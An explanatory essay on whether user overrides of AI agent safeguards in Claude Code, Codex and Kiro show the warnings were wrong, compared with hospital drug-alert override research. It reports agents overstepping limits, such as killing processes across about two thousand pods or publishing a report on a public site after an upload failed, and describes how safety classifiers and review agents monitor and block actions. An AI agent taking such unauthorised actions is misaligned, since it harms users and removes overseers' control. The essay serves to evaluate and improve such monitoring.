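# User overrides of AI agent safety warnings as evidence of whether the warnings were right

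## What can be learned when a user overrides a warning?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running commands, deleting files or sending messages. Some of its mistakes are hard to undo, so companies that sell agents usually add a safeguard, which may be a rule, a classifier or a second model, to check proposed actions before they run. The safeguard blocks actions it flags as risky, but in many products the user can let them run anyway. Anyone with a record of these decisions can look at what came of the actions users allowed, but the results may not be a reliable test of the safeguard. Hospitals have faced the same problem for two decades with prescribing software, whose warnings about risky drug orders doctors often overrule.

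*How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from Anthropic's internal incident log. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and it can exist both on the user's machine and on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic designed its safeguard to stop this, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies.

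Suppose the safeguard stops the command and the user then reviews it. If the user approves, the command deletes the branches, and people can later find out whether a colleague needed one. If the user declines, the branches remain and nobody learns whether they were needed. They may have been unused for years, in which case stopping the command prevented no harm.

The deletion command is a flagged action, one the safeguard judged risky and stopped, at least until someone decides whether to let it run. The stop is a warning if the user can let the action run without leaving the product's current mode, and a hard block otherwise. An override is the user's decision to let a flagged action run. A warning is heeded if the user does not let the action run, even if they never noticed the warning.

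A developer would like to know the block precision, *p*, which is the share of flagged actions that would have caused harm had they run. If *p* is 0.9, nine in ten stops were worth making. If it is 0.01, users face 99 needless stops for each useful one, which may still be worthwhile if the useful one stops an action that would have wiped a production database. Sorting the warnings by whether the user overrode them and whether the action would have caused harm shows how much of the information needed to calculate *p* can be observed.

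| | User overrides, so the action runs | User heeds, so the action does not run |
|---|---|---|
| Action would do harm | Observable: the damage follows | Not observable: harm averted |
| Action would do no harm | Observable: nothing bad follows | Not observable: needless stop |

Block precision, *p*, is the share of all warnings that fall in the table's top row, where the action is harmful. The record shows how many overridden actions were harmful and how many were harmless (the left-hand column), but gives only a total for the actions users didn't run (the right-hand column). Suppose users override 150 of 200 warnings and six of those 150 actions do harm. The harm rate among overrides is then 4%, but the other 50 actions never ran, so *p* could be anywhere from 3%, if all 50 would have been harmless, to 28%, if all 50 would have done harm. The counts alone cannot narrow that range. Where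 *p* falls within it depends on how well users tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

The error rates that developers publish are also not enough to calculate *p*, because *p* depends on how often the agent attempts something harmful, which varies with the agent, its users and their work. Anthropic ran its classifier over 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and reported that it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. On a separate set of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the classifier let 17% through. At those rates, if an agent attempts 10,000 harmless actions and 10 harmful ones, the classifier stops about 40 of the harmless actions and 8 of the harmful ones, so *p* is about 17%. If the agent attempts 100 harmful actions instead of 10, the classifier stops about 83 of them, and *p* rises to about 67%.

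### Selective labels

Statisticians call this kind of gap the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail. A judge learns whether a defendant comes back to court only if the judge releases that defendant. If one in ten released defendants fails to appear, it doesn't follow that one in ten of the jailed would have done so, because judges jailed them for a reason, and part of that reason may be something no dataset records, such as how the defendant behaved in the courtroom. Adjusting for age, charge and prior record accounts only for the reasons that were recorded. The paper works around this by using the fact that some human decision-makers are more lenient than others.

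*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a general problem in which the data for an evaluation come from the decision system that one is trying to improve. A user who overrides an agent's warning is like a judge who releases a defendant, and heeded warnings are like defendants kept in jail, because we cannot observe what would have happened otherwise.

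The comparison with a judge is imperfect. A judge has no part in the events of the case, but the user wrote the request that the agent was carrying out and may know that the old branches are dead. Logs tend to leave out that kind of knowledge. A judge also sees every defendant, while a user may never look at a flagged action.

If a safeguard misses a harmful action, the action runs and someone may find the damage. A needless stop is harder to detect because the action never runs, and the only trace is the user's annoyance. Overrides are appealing as evidence because they are nearly the only cases in ordinary use where an action is stopped and then runs anyway, so its outcome can be observed.

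### What happens to a flagged action in Claude Code

Claude Code's older, manual mode asks the user before it runs commands or changes files. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the actions instead, and the user hears about few of them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode by default since August 14, 2026. File reads and most edits inside the project go ahead without review, while most shell commands and network operations go to the classifier.

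When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer path and not to engineer a way around the block. The user sees a notification and can find the action in a list of recent denials. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can then mark the action for retry with one keystroke, and Claude Code sends the model a message that it may try again. Because the approval permits a retry but doesn't require one, counting approvals in a log doesn't establish how many actions ran.

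The user can also override by writing to the agent. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* reproduces the rule that covers the branch example. The rule is a "soft" denial, which a user's intent can clear, but only if the user names both the destructive operation and its target. A message that asks the agent to delete specific remote branches is enough, but "Clean up the branches" or a general permission to delete is not. Such an approval normally covers one action, so the next deletion is blocked too unless the user has given standing permission.

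Under this rule, a user who names the branches to delete in the opening request normally isn't blocked, so there is no warning to override. Another user who wants the same branches deleted but phrases the request loosely is stopped and then approves the deletion. The result is the same, but only the second case enters the override data. The flagged actions are therefore weighted towards those that users hadn't spelled out, and *p* describes that population, which changes as people learn how to word their requests.

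Auto mode also pauses after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. Approving the prompted action resumes auto mode. These thresholds have not changed since Anthropic first described the design, but the handling of unattended runs has. At first, a run with no user interface ended when it reached a threshold. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a run that can't prompt anyone skips the blocked action and continues. No user makes a decision in either version, so these runs can add to the count of flagged actions but not to the count of overrides.

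Some denials are "hard", meaning that a user cannot clear them by stating their intent. Anthropic's only built-in hard denial covers data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets to an outside destination, but organisations can add their own. Administrators can also forbid actions through permission rules that apply before the classifier runs. A user who still wants a hard-denied action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The outcome then occurs outside auto mode, and anyone who wants to link it to the denial has to match a block in one place with a command in another. Override records therefore contain almost no evidence about whether blocks on data exfiltration are right.

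The count should also exclude actions that Claude Code blocks without a verdict, which happens when the classifier's response is unreadable or a separate safety check refuses the classifier's own request. Nothing has judged these actions risky, so including them would lower the estimate of *p* for reasons unrelated to the classifier's judgement. Claude Code keeps them out of its list of recent denials. For the real denials, an organisation can install a hook, a small program that runs on each one and captures the exact input that the classifier blocked. These records supply the denominator but not the outcomes.

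### What happens in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, does most of its work inside a sandbox that limits which files it can write to and, by default, blocks network access. Any action that goes beyond these limits requires approval. Auto-review, a feature OpenAI released in April 2026, sends the approval request to a second agent instead of the user.

A denial in Codex also goes to the agent first. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, as of May 2026, the agent may then continue with a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user, but it may not use a workaround to get the same result. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, end the agent's current turn.

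An override in Codex is narrower than in Claude Code. The user types a command, sees up to ten recent denials, and picks one to approve. The approval covers one retry of that exact action in the same context, and the retry is reviewed again. The reviewing agent sees that the user has approved the action, but it still applies the policy and can deny the action again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that class of denial. A Codex override can therefore end with the action not running, and such a case belongs with the unobserved outcomes despite the user's approval. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the end of July 2026, so details of this procedure may have changed.

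Few agent actions reached a person in a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use reported in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to an automated reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

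OpenAI labels these figures illustrative and notes that the ratios vary with the task and the sandbox settings, and seven flagged actions is a very small sample. In four of the seven, the agent did something else, and no human considered the denied action unless a user went back through the list of denials. The right-hand column of the table does not distinguish these four cases from refusals that a user considered. In the other three, a user had the chance to decide, but a user whom the agent asks for help may give a new instruction and never approve the original command. Even if all three ended in approval, collecting a hundred observed outcomes would take about 330,000 actions. Trębacz and colleagues list user overrides among the things OpenAI monitors, but they do not report how many there were or how the overridden actions turned out.

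In manual mode, all 720 of those boundary crossings would have gone to the user. Users would have made far more decisions, but few would be overrides in the sense used here. A manual permission prompt appears because a command belongs to a broad class, such as anything that touches the network, and no reviewer has judged that particular command to be risky. Users approve more than 90% of these prompts in Claude Code, so pooling those approvals with approvals of flagged actions would make any safeguard seem to warn far too often.

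Products also differ in which cases they refer to the user. In Kiro, Amazon's programming tool, a reviewing model approves routine actions, blocks those it judges unsafe and asks the user only when it is unsure (Giri and Raina, 2026, *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*). Its users therefore decide mainly borderline cases, and the harm rate among actions they approve would be weak evidence about the actions Kiro blocks with confidence. Override rates from different products are not comparable until someone has checked which flagged actions each product shows its users.

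### Four things that go by the name of "label"

Scoring a safeguard requires a right answer for each flagged action, called a label in machine learning. In this setting, people use the word for at least four different things, and the branch example can produce all of them. The user approves the deletion, which is an override decision. The user adds that the branches are all merged, which is a stated reason. Two weeks later a colleague looks for unmerged work and finds it gone, which is an observed outcome. A senior engineer then gives an expert's later judgement, concluding from the transcript that the safeguard was right to stop the command, whatever happened afterwards, because the original request never covered the server.

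Of these, the override decision is the easiest to collect, and developers already use similar decisions. OpenAI's headline figure for usability, a 99.1% approval rate on requests to leave the sandbox, comes from running Auto-review on requests that users had approved. This is a fair measure of how rarely the reviewer would obstruct users. Some of the remaining 0.9% will be needless denials, but some may be dangerous commands that a user approved too readily and the reviewer caught. The measure counts both as errors by the reviewer because it treats the user's approval as the correct answer.

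Stated reasons could help to separate those two. Unlike "just do it", a statement that the branches are merged is a claim a colleague can check. But the override procedures that Anthropic and OpenAI document do not ask for a reason. Claude Code's rule about naming the operation and its target comes closest, but it establishes only what the user wants done, not why it would be safe.

Of the four, only the observed outcome is direct evidence about *p* as defined, and it exists only where the action ran. It also arrives late. In the example, a log that closed after a day would have recorded the deletion as harmless.

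Experts can also judge actions that were never carried out. Anthropic describes three incidents that auto mode prevented inside the company. In one, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software, and queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Nobody has to run those commands to know what they would have done. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. Whether that would have done damage depends on what the report contained and who found it, so a reviewer who calls it harmful is making a forecast. An expert can fill in the right-hand column of the table with some confidence for the first sort of action and much less for the second.

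Published evaluations often mix these labels. Anthropic drew its 52 cases of overstepping from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test set combines users' decisions with later judgements. To compare real sessions from May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade those its safety pipeline had already flagged, using one scale for the severity of the harm and another for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The second scale is there because people sometimes deliberately ask for destructive actions. If a user explicitly asks to delete a production table, the deletion scores high on both scales. Whether a safeguard was right to stop it depends on whether the label means any harm or only harm the user didn't want. Block precision as defined here counts harm whether or not the user wanted it, so a test set built around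 unwanted actions will give a different number for the same safeguard.

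## Does an override show that the warning was wrong?

The quickest way to estimate block precision, *p*, from a log is to count every override as a false alarm and every heeded warning as a good catch. The estimate is then 1 − *o*, where *o* is the share of warnings that users override. This requires only the override rate, so there is no need to wait for outcomes or pay an expert. If users override 150 of 200 warnings, the estimated block precision is 25%.

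The shortcut wrongly counts a warning as false when a user lets a harmful action run, which lowers the estimate. It wrongly counts a warning as correct when a user declines a harmless action or never looks at it, which raises the estimate. The estimate is right only if these two errors are equally common. For instance, if six of the 150 overridden actions did harm, 25% is correct only if exactly six of the 50 heeded warnings were about harmless actions.

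### The case for believing the user

A user often knows things that the safeguard doesn't. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the output of those commands so that hostile text in a file or web page can't influence the classifier's decision. Anthropic acknowledges that this also removes useful information. If the user never mentioned a particular job on a computing cluster, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in a query result or made it up, but the user can scroll up and check.

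Users also decide what is allowed. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), an evaluation of eight guardrail configurations, holds an operation fixed and varies the permission for it, because the same action can be acceptable in one case and forbidden in another. In interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that permission decisions depend on the action's scope and risk, the task and the environment. Practitioners also cared whether the action matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it. Someone who weighs these factors before overriding a warning can probably judge the action better than a classifier can. But interviews record how people describe their decisions, and people may take less care when they have already answered dozens of prompts that day.

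In some settings, most overrides are probably responses to false alarms. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 allergy alerts at a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, where prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. In 70% of the alerts the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded. If those patients came to no harm, which the researchers assumed but did not check, prescribers were right to dismiss most of the alerts. However, prescribers also overrode 98.8% of the alerts for patients with no record of having had the drug. Because they overrode nearly every alert, an override is almost no evidence of whether the alert was false.

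What an override settles also differs from what block precision measures. In the branch example, the user's approval settles whether the request covered the server, so the stop was useful because it got an answer. But if the branches hold a colleague's unmerged work, the approved deletion still destroys it. An override is good evidence that the user wants the action, and it usually settles whether the action is authorised, but the user may have no idea whether the action is harmless.

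### What people approved in a simulated day

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, calendar work, airport travel and planning. The assigned tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, Yan's term for actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions. The simulation involved no real accounts or money.

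Yan compared three permission designs. In the first, 34 participants approved or denied every action. In the second, a model reviewed the actions for 44 participants and passed the doubtful ones to them. In the third, 35 participants set rules in advance for four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data). They chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never do it.

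The design with a reviewing model is the closest to a safeguard whose warnings users can override. The model received the task and a neutral description of each action, and Yan ran it beforehand so that every participant got the same verdicts. It let eight actions through and escalated ten, including all seven overreach actions. Judged as a detector of overreach, it raised three false alarms by escalating the required actions of moving a promotional email to the trash, booking a $35 ride and deleting a duplicate itinerary.

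Participants in this group approved 142 of the 308 overreach actions put to them (46.1%). The rate varied widely between actions.

| Overreach action | Approved when users decided every action | Approved after a model escalated it | Approved when a standing rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
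| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Participants distinguished between the actions, approving the phone call far more often than the public post. The phone call, which plenty of people would welcome, raises the average approval rate. Without it, the model-review group still approved 105 of 264 overreach actions, or 40%.

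People with standing rules also approved more of the overreach they were asked about, 67% against 40% among people who decided every action. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because people with standing rules saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about, and Yan recruited some of them later without random assignment. But the seven actions were the same in both designs, so it would be odd to conclude from the higher approval rate that the actions were safer.

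A defender of the shortcut could reply that overreach isn't harm. A $12 insurance policy may be a sensible purchase, and it is arguably no longer unauthorised once the user approves it. Perhaps these participants had decided that they wanted it. Yan has some evidence on this from the group with standing rules, who answered questions about similar actions before the day began. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" later got a prompt for the matching action, and participants approved 24 of the 56. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or they may not have been paying much attention, and the study doesn't show which. They also had less reason to refuse than they would have had at home, because nothing of their own was at stake.

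### What the shortcut would have reported

If block precision means the share of prompts that concerned overreach, the reviewer's precision in the model-review group was 70%. Yan does not calculate this, but it follows from the published figures. The 44 participants saw ten prompts each, and seven of every ten concerned overreach, which gives 308 out of 440.

To calculate the shortcut's result, we also need the number of approvals for the other 132 prompts, which concerned required actions. The paper doesn't list these, but it reports that 96.9% of required actions were completed in this group. The 44 participants had 11 required actions each, or 484 in total, of which 469 ran and 15 did not. The model had let eight of the 11 through automatically, so all 15 must be refusals among the 132 prompts, and participants approved the other 117. Adding the 142 approvals of overreach gives 259 approvals,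 against 181 refusals. The shortcut would therefore give a precision of about 41%.

Rounding doesn't affect this, because 469 is the only whole number that rounds to 96.9% of 484. The overreach counts also match the paper's separate figure that this group blocked 53.9% of overreach, since participants refused 166 of 308.

The error comes almost entirely from the overrides. The shortcut labels all 259 approved prompts as false alarms, but 142 of them (55%) concerned overreach. Its assumption about refusals is much more accurate, since 166 of the 181 refused prompts (92%) did concern overreach. Approval still provided some evidence, because participants approved 89% of the required actions but only 46% of the overreach. An override should therefore lower one's confidence in a warning, but in this study an overridden warning was still more likely than not to have correctly identified overreach.

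*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that allows a similar check, because the researchers fixed in advance which requests were unsafe. They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 agent actions each, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. In one scenario, the user wants an outside auditor to receive summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a user who knows exactly what they have forbidden may still not know that the file contains it.

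Each volunteer used one of four interfaces. The plainest showed a short description of the action, and the others added information. With the plainest interface, volunteers approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests and 110 of 120 safe ones. They turned down 64 of the 240 requests in total, so the shortcut would give 27%. The table gives the same calculation for the other interfaces and for the model-review group in Yan's study.

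| Study and what the user saw | Prompts that broke the user's limits or went beyond the task | Precision the shortcut would report |
|---|---|---|
| Yan, description of the action | 70% | 41% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 27% |
| Same study, exact details of the action | 50% | 33% |
| Same study, details, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 50% | 40% |
| Same study, the same facts organised around the combined effect | 50% | 45% |

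No safeguard had flagged these requests, so the 50% reflects the experiment's design, not any product's precision. The two plainer interfaces also left out the user's restrictions, which a real user would presumably remember. The last two rows are the fairer test, and volunteers still approved 39 and 29 of the 120 unsafe requests in them. The interval around the difference between these two interfaces includes zero, so Hossain and colleagues could not establish that the second was better. Even so, the shortcut produces four different results for the same mix of requests. A developer who improved the prompt and then counted overrides would conclude that the warnings had become more accurate, when only the users' decisions had improved.

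### When the total is right and the labels are wrong

The shortcut of treating overridden warnings as wrong and the rest as right sometimes gives an accurate total. For *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 medication alerts from an emergency department in Seoul and judged 28 of them, or 7.3%, clinically relevant. Doctors had overridden 355, so the shortcut would count the other 27, or 7.1%, as right.

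That near-perfect match arose because two kinds of error almost cancelled out. Doctors overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts, and 14 of the 27 alerts they did not override were irrelevant. The overrides therefore give a good estimate of the overall rate, but someone using them to decide which alerts to switch off would have the wrong label for more than half of the relevant ones.

Park and colleagues counted 355 overrides only after reading the medical records. The hospital's log had classed 182 of the 382 alerts as not overridden, but many doctors had withdrawn the order and then entered the same prescription again, and the researchers counted a repeat within 48 hours as an override. By the log's classification, 7% of overridden alerts and 7.7% of the others were relevant, so relevance was almost unrelated to the logged response. The researchers had chosen alerts that doctors often override,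 and the reviewers agreed only moderately on relevance, so other alerts might show a larger difference. A coding agent's log could miss overrides in the same way, since a user can decline a flagged command and then type it into a terminal.

### User decisions as labels in published evaluations

AI developers use versions of this shortcut too, though usually for a narrower purpose. OpenAI calculated a 99.1% approval rate for Auto-review on a sample of internal traffic from March 2026, treating users' approvals as correct. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100% on this measure and repeat every mistake the users had made. One reason Trębacz and colleagues give for building the reviewer is that some users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences.

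OpenAI measures Auto-review's safety on synthetic cases because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous requests. In those cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped. In production, OpenAI counts user overrides as friction, alongside delays and rejection rates, and does not rely on them to measure safety. An override that led to damage would therefore add to the same count as a harmless one unless someone linked it to the outcome.

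Anthropic's 52 real cases of overstepping each began with an employee's denial or a later flag, so they exclude dangerous commands that an employee approved without anyone noticing the result. The classifier's 17% miss rate therefore applies only to dangers that somebody noticed. Unnoticed dangers may also be harder for a classifier to spot. If there were equal numbers of noticed and unnoticed dangers, and the classifier missed 43% of the unnoticed ones, its overall miss rate would be 30%. The unnoticed dangers might instead be easy cases that people approved out of habit, and then the overall rate could be below 17%.

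Consent is hard to interpret. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, but had not mentioned a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. Counting every override as a false alarm makes the same mistake, because it assumes that a user who approved an action understood and accepted everything it would do.

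Anthropic graded flagged sessions and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions already looked suspicious, so the percentages don't show how common such harm is overall. They do show that it can get through manual approval, and treating approval as a sign of safety would mean counting any approval that led to such harm as evidence that the action was safe.

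Medical researchers have made the assumption more openly. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, built a system that flags unusual treatment decisions after heart surgery. Groups of three doctors judged 222 of its alerts, and the share they found useful rose from 25% for the weakest alerts to 66% for the strongest. Hauskrecht and colleagues compared these results with published override rates of 49% to 96% for drug safety alerts, assuming that these rates "closely approximate false alert rates". They had just noted that clinicians worn down by frequent alerts may override important ones too. The comparison is between doctors' considered opinions of one system and busy prescribers' reactions to others. If those prescribers dismissed many sound alerts, the drug alert systems were better than the comparison suggests.

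Newer studies still use acceptance rates to judge whether alerts are relevant. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* reports that prescribers accepted 56.55% of alerts from MedGuard, a machine-learning system. It contrasts this with override rates of 46.2% to 96.2% for rule-based systems as part of its argument that machine learning reduces irrelevant alerts. Machine learning may well do that, but the acceptance rate is weak evidence for it, because prescribers could accept a MedGuard alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which need not change the prescription.

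### Do stated reasons make better labels?

If users say why they are overriding a warning, it should be possible to separate "this warning is wrong" from "I accept the risk". In *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides*, Rehr and colleagues (2018) tested the most direct reason of the first kind, "Inaccurate warning", in six intensive care units at a large academic hospital. Clinicians there could override an alert without explanation or pick a reason from a list that included this one. They picked it for 268 (1.0%) of 26,501 overrides in five months.

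The researchers then checked the 93 overrides that concerned drug doses, drug allergies or interactions between drugs. Two reviewers read each patient's chart and judged whether the override was appropriate, using criteria set in advance, and a physician settled disagreements. They judged 61 of the overrides (66%) appropriate, though the result depended heavily on the type of alert. An earlier study had found a somewhat lower rate, 53%, for overrides in general.

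| Alert type | Overrides marked "Inaccurate warning" | Reviewers judged the override appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 48 | 40 (83%) |
| Dose | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Drug interaction | 15 | 0 |

For allergy alerts, reviewers found real faults by looking at the reasons for the overrides. Thirty of the 40 appropriate overrides were for patients who had already tolerated the drug. In another case, a hospital record listed a seafood allergy as an iodine allergy, so the system warned against amiodarone, a heart drug that contains iodine. Clinicians knew these alerts were wrong but corrected only one of the allergy records, so the rest could trigger the same alert again.

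The criteria partly explain the zero for interactions. Reviewers counted an override as inappropriate if the combination put the patient at any risk of the harm in question, however rare, and few interaction alerts could be inaccurate by that standard. Most of the 15 involved drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, and the clinicians may have thought that close monitoring in intensive care made the risk acceptable. If so, they used "Inaccurate warning" to mean that the warning didn't matter for that patient. Rehr and colleagues did not check whether any patients came to harm, so the study doesn't show who was right.

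The 66% also may not hold for the other 99% of overrides. Only 22 of the 493 clinicians who overrode an alert ever chose this reason, and they may have been unusually careful. Other reasons on the list, such as "Benefit outweighs risk" and "Will monitor", imply that the warning was accurate and the clinician went ahead anyway, yet the shortcut counts those overrides as false alarms too.

The reasons people give for overrides are useful only if they choose them deliberately. In Birmingham, prescribers gave "Interaction noted, will take precautions" for 42.8% of overridden allergy alerts and "Allergy information not correct" for 0.4%. Doctors there told Masud and colleagues that they often expect a false alert and select a meaningless reason, such as the default. The estimated precision of those alerts would be about 1% if every override counted as a false alarm, but above 99% if only overrides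 marked "Allergy information not correct" did.

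## What did hospitals find when they checked overridden drug alerts?

Clinicians often pick a reason just to get past an alert, so hospital researchers usually judge overrides from patients' records. They check whether the clinician had good grounds to override and, less often, whether the patient was harmed. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overridden alerts, only five of which looked for harm.

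### How the studies work

One of those five, by Wong and colleagues (2018), covered six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. When a clinician signed a drug order, the prescribing software checked it against the patient's record and displayed an alert if, for example, the new drug interacted with one the patient was already taking. The clinician could override the alert and continue. Over about ten months, clinicians saw 24,231 alerts of five types and overrode 88.5% of them. The researchers selected 2,448 overridden alerts in categories that an earlier pilot suggested were common or dangerous.

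Two clinical pharmacists independently judged each override using criteria the team had set in advance. These included whether the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction, what their ECG showed beforehand, and whether they were receiving the drug only for comfort at the end of life. The pharmacists called an override appropriate if it met such criteria, and they agreed on 92% of cases.

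The team then looked for adverse drug events, which are injuries caused by a medicine. One reviewer read the charts of patients who had received the drug and summarised any relevant laboratory results and notes. Two others, who did not know the pharmacists' verdict, decided whether each patient had suffered a definite event, a possible one or none.

An appropriate override does not show that the alert was a false alarm, because a rule may correctly detect that two drugs interact while the doctor has a good reason to prescribe both. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 307 overridden alerts from two Saudi hospitals. It concluded that the software had displayed 80% of the alerts correctly according to its own rules, and that clinicians had overridden 79% appropriately. In at least about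 60% of the cases, therefore, the alert was correct by the software's rules and the clinician was still right to override it.

### Judging the alert and the response separately

McCoy and colleagues (2012) dealt with this by having reviewers judge separately whether the alert was appropriate for the patient and whether the clinician's response was appropriate, which produces four categories. They applied this framework to 487 alerts at Vanderbilt University Hospital in Tennessee, where the software warned clinicians if a patient's kidney function changed while the patient was taking a drug that can damage the kidneys or that the kidneys clear. Park and colleagues later used an adapted version for their 382 emergency department alerts in Seoul.

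| Reviewers' verdict on the alert and the response | McCoy's name for it | Vanderbilt | Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both appropriate | Success | 317 (65%) | 13 (3%) |
| Alert appropriate, response not | Provider non-adherence | 74 (15%) | 15 (4%) |
| Alert inappropriate, response appropriate | Justifiable override | 88 (18%) | 340 (89%) |
| Both inappropriate | Unintended adverse consequence | 8 (2%) | 8 (2%) |
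| Response impossible to judge | None | 0 | 6 (2%) |

McCoy's last category covers clinicians who followed bad advice. A needless warning can therefore cause harm, for instance if a doctor responds by lowering a correct dose. An agent that abandons a harmless command for a worse alternative would be a similar case.

The Vanderbilt results also show that treating every override as a false alarm can badly underestimate precision. According to HealthExec's *JAMIA*, a trade-press account of the study, clinicians initially overrode 400 of the 487 alerts (82%). Counting those overrides as false alarms would put precision at 18%, but the reviewers considered 391 of the alerts (80%) appropriate. Many clinicians had only postponed a decision, and within 24 hours they had changed or stopped 47% of the drugs concerned. In Seoul, the first click was also a poor record of what doctors eventually did,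 but the error ran the other way, because they withdrew many orders and then entered them again.

Expert reviewers make mistakes too. The Vanderbilt reviewers, all kidney specialists, agreed on 85% of alerts, but reviewers will often agree by chance when most alerts are appropriate. After correcting for chance, their agreement was only moderate. Some were more willing than others to wait for another blood test before calling a drug order dangerous.

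### Why the rates vary so much

Across the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The 29.4% is for outpatient alerts about drugs and kidney function, and the 100% is for outpatient alerts about recorded anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The share judged appropriate also varied widely within a single type of alert, from 0% to 95% for drug interactions, although the 0% comes from the 15 overrides marked "Inaccurate warning" in the study by Rehr and colleagues.

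Nanji and colleagues (2018) found a similar spread inside one hospital, where clinicians overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers judged about 60% of all overrides in the study appropriate, but the rate varied widely by type of alert. It was 98% for duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5% for allergy alerts, but only 26.4% for alerts that suggested a substitute because of the patient's age and 2.2% for those that suggested one because of poor kidney function. The hospital's overall rate therefore depends mostly on how many alerts of each type its software produced.

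The share of overrides judged appropriate can also depend on which overrides are reviewed. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, judged 68.2% of 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts appropriate, but they took all 496 from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. If these clinicians are less careful than their colleagues, as they may be, the figure for all clinicians would be higher. This bias may be small, because the study that reported the 29.4% figure, *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, found only a slightly higher rate of appropriate overrides among clinicians who overrode less often.

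In Saudi Arabia, Alsaidan and colleagues reviewed similar numbers of most alert types, even though duplicate-drug alerts made up about 80% of the 4.4 million that the software generated. Their 79% therefore describes the sample better than the hospitals. Overrides of allergy alerts were among the least often appropriate there (62% for one kind and 43% for another), but Nanji and colleagues found them among the most often appropriate. A team can't assume that a type of alert with a good record in one system will have one in another.

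Kidney alerts are the clearest example, because researchers have reviewed them under different software.

| Kidney-related alerts | Share clinicians overrode | Overrides reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatients, 2009–2011 | 78% | 29% |
| Boston intensive care, 2009–2011 | 74% | 27% |
| Boston intensive care, 2016–2017 | 97% | 88% |
| Inpatients, 2017–2018: "dose change" | 100% | 91% |
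| Inpatients, 2017–2018: "avoid medication" | 100% | 77% |

Between the two intensive care studies, the Boston hospital replaced software it had built itself with a commercial product. The old kidney alerts were specific to the patient. The new ones included many about potassium and magnesium orders, which the old system had not flagged and which Wong and colleagues considered clinically insignificant. These accounted for half of the overridden kidney alerts in the later study. The share of appropriate overrides could therefore have tripled without clinicians becoming more careful, because they were receiving more alerts that should be overridden.

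### How often did patients come to harm?

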